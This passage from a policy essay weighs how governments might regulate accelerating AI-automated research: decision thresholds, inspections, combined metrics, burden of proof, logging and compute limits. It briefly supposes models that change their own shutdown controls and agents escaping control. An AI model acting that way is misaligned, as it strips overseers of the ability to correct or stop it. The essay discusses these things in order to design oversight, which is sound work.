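One answer to these problems is to attach a milder consequence to the number. How sure a regulator should be before acting depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If F is the cost of acting needlessly and M is the cost of failing to act when action was needed, it makes sense to act once the probability that the line has been crossed exceeds

F / (F + M)

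For example, suppose a missed acceleration does 20 units of harm, a needless inspection 1 and a needless halt 20. An inspection is then worthwhile once the probability of acceleration reaches 1/21, or about 5%, and a halt once it reaches 50%. The rough calculation for Anthropic's July models gave a 45% chance that progress had doubled, which would easily justify an inspection but not quite justify a halt. Nobody knows the real values, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion to end in catastrophe would assign far more harm to a missed acceleration in both cases. But an inspection will still be justified at a lower probability than a halt as long as a needless inspection does less harm than a needless halt.

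Fist and colleagues propose a middle option. If automated AI R&D passed a threshold at which it was likely to pose severe risks, the government would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

Inspections would also require only a small staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Four such reviews a year at each of five companies would take about 550 person-weeks, or full-time work for around a dozen people. They would need unusual expertise and the right to see what METR saw.

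In the United States, the obvious body to do this is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it lacks the authority and independence. It tests advanced models and employs some of the best technical staff in Washington, but neither the companies nor the rest of the government have to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The White House removed its new head four days into the job in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. The centre has since been given a new name that includes "Super Intelligence". In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

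Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, but it also lacks direct regulatory powers. Chan and colleagues point to older regulators as models, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work inside power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A law that relied on inspection would have to give inspectors similar access and let them publish conclusions that neither the company nor the government likes.

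Even good inspectors might not settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because each side at the workshop described by Toner and colleagues could easily explain away the other's evidence. They could still establish narrower facts, such as which internal models exist and how much of the research those models do.

### Combining several measures

A rule could require several measures to cross a line. Take three measures that each miss a real acceleration 20% of the time and give a false alarm 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the rule's reliability depends on how many of them have to agree:

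| Rule | False alarms | Real accelerations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 49% | 99% |
| At least two | 10% | 90% |
| All three | 1% | 51% |

Requiring two out of three measures to cross the line before a legal duty or ban applies halves the rates of both false triggers and missed cases. A company that wanted to stay below the line would also have to manipulate two figures at once.

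In practice the errors are not independent. The code share, the automation share and the computing power spent on agents all rise when a company uses more agents, whether or not its research gets faster, so counting them as three separate signs would be a mistake. It would be better to take one measure from each stage of research: computing power for agents as the input, the automation share for the process, and the slope of an index for the output.

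For example, a rule could set thresholds of one agent-hour per hour of human work, a quarter of AI R&D work led by AI, and a progress multiplier of 1.5. Anthropic's own figures for August and September 2026 reach all three, so such a rule could have applied about two months before METR's assessment appeared. However, these thresholds were chosen after the fact, which makes them look well placed, and the agent-hours figure covers more than research.

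Chan and colleagues suggest interpreting some measures together. For example, a larger role for AI in high-stakes research decisions and more frequent defects in its work are more worrying together than either is alone. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. Combining figures protects trade secrets but can hide the company of most concern. If AI leads 60% of the work at one developer and 10% at each of four others, the average across the five is 20%.

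### Making the developer prove its case

Because the data are so uncertain, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. If the estimated range for the speedup includes 2, a regulator can't show with high confidence that the pace of progress has doubled, and a developer can't show that it hasn't. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to collect better data and let outsiders see them, whereas putting it on the regulator rewards the developer for keeping the evidence vague.

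Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Khanna's licensing plan would work in roughly the same way, since a developer would need approval before going ahead.

A small developer may be unable to prove that its rate of progress hasn't doubled. If a company has finished only three models in four months and measures its usual gain of 15 points a year, the table of margins above puts the upper limit at 40. That is more than the 30 points that would count as doubling, so the company couldn't rule it out even if its pace hadn't changed. A company with seven models over a year could rule it out, because its upper limit would be 22. The rule would therefore favour large developers that train many models, which are the ones most likely to be accelerating.

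A law could reduce this problem by shifting the burden of proof to a company only after a simpler measure, such as its spending on research agents, passes a threshold. The company would then have to show that its progress had not doubled, or accept closer supervision until it could.

This would still give the regulator much power, because the regulator would decide what counts as proof. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. This is a practical concern in Washington. According to Transformer, the administration's decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came out of a contest between people with access to the president, and the technical evaluations seem to have had little influence. The risk is greater under the AI Kill Switch Act if an official can order a shutdown without citing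 any measured value.

### Regulating the activity instead of its effect

Lawmakers could regulate what AI systems do, which doesn't require estimating a speedup. For example, Khanna would ban models that change their own shutdown controls. Complete logs would show a court immediately whether a model had made such a change and whether a person had authorised it. Stan reports that Khanna would also make it a crime for employees to disable logging.

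A similar rule could require a named person to approve each large training run. Another could require companies to test research agents on networks with no outside connection, an option Chan and colleagues include. Such rules pass most of the five tests. They also address loss of control more directly than a speedup threshold does, since a company can lose control of an agent even when the company's research is going slowly.

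Rules that keep a person in charge do much less to limit the pace of AI research. Such a rule would have allowed nearly all of the acceleration at Anthropic. Approval can also become a formality. An engineer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An inspector could check approval times and ask people to explain decisions they had signed, but the inspector's conclusion would be a judgement about the quality of supervision, which a company could dispute.

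A broader rule could limit the computing power that a company uses for research agents. This use is already measured automatically, and it directly affects the pace of research. Chan and colleagues propose tools for pausing research workloads, which would make such a limit enforceable at short notice.

The limit would need frequent revision, however. If the computing power agents need for the same work halved every nine months, roughly the rate at which training has become more efficient since GPT-2, a fixed limit would allow twice as much research after nine months and more than six times as much after two years. The legislature would have to let an agency lower the limit regularly, and the agency would again need to know how much research the agents were getting done.
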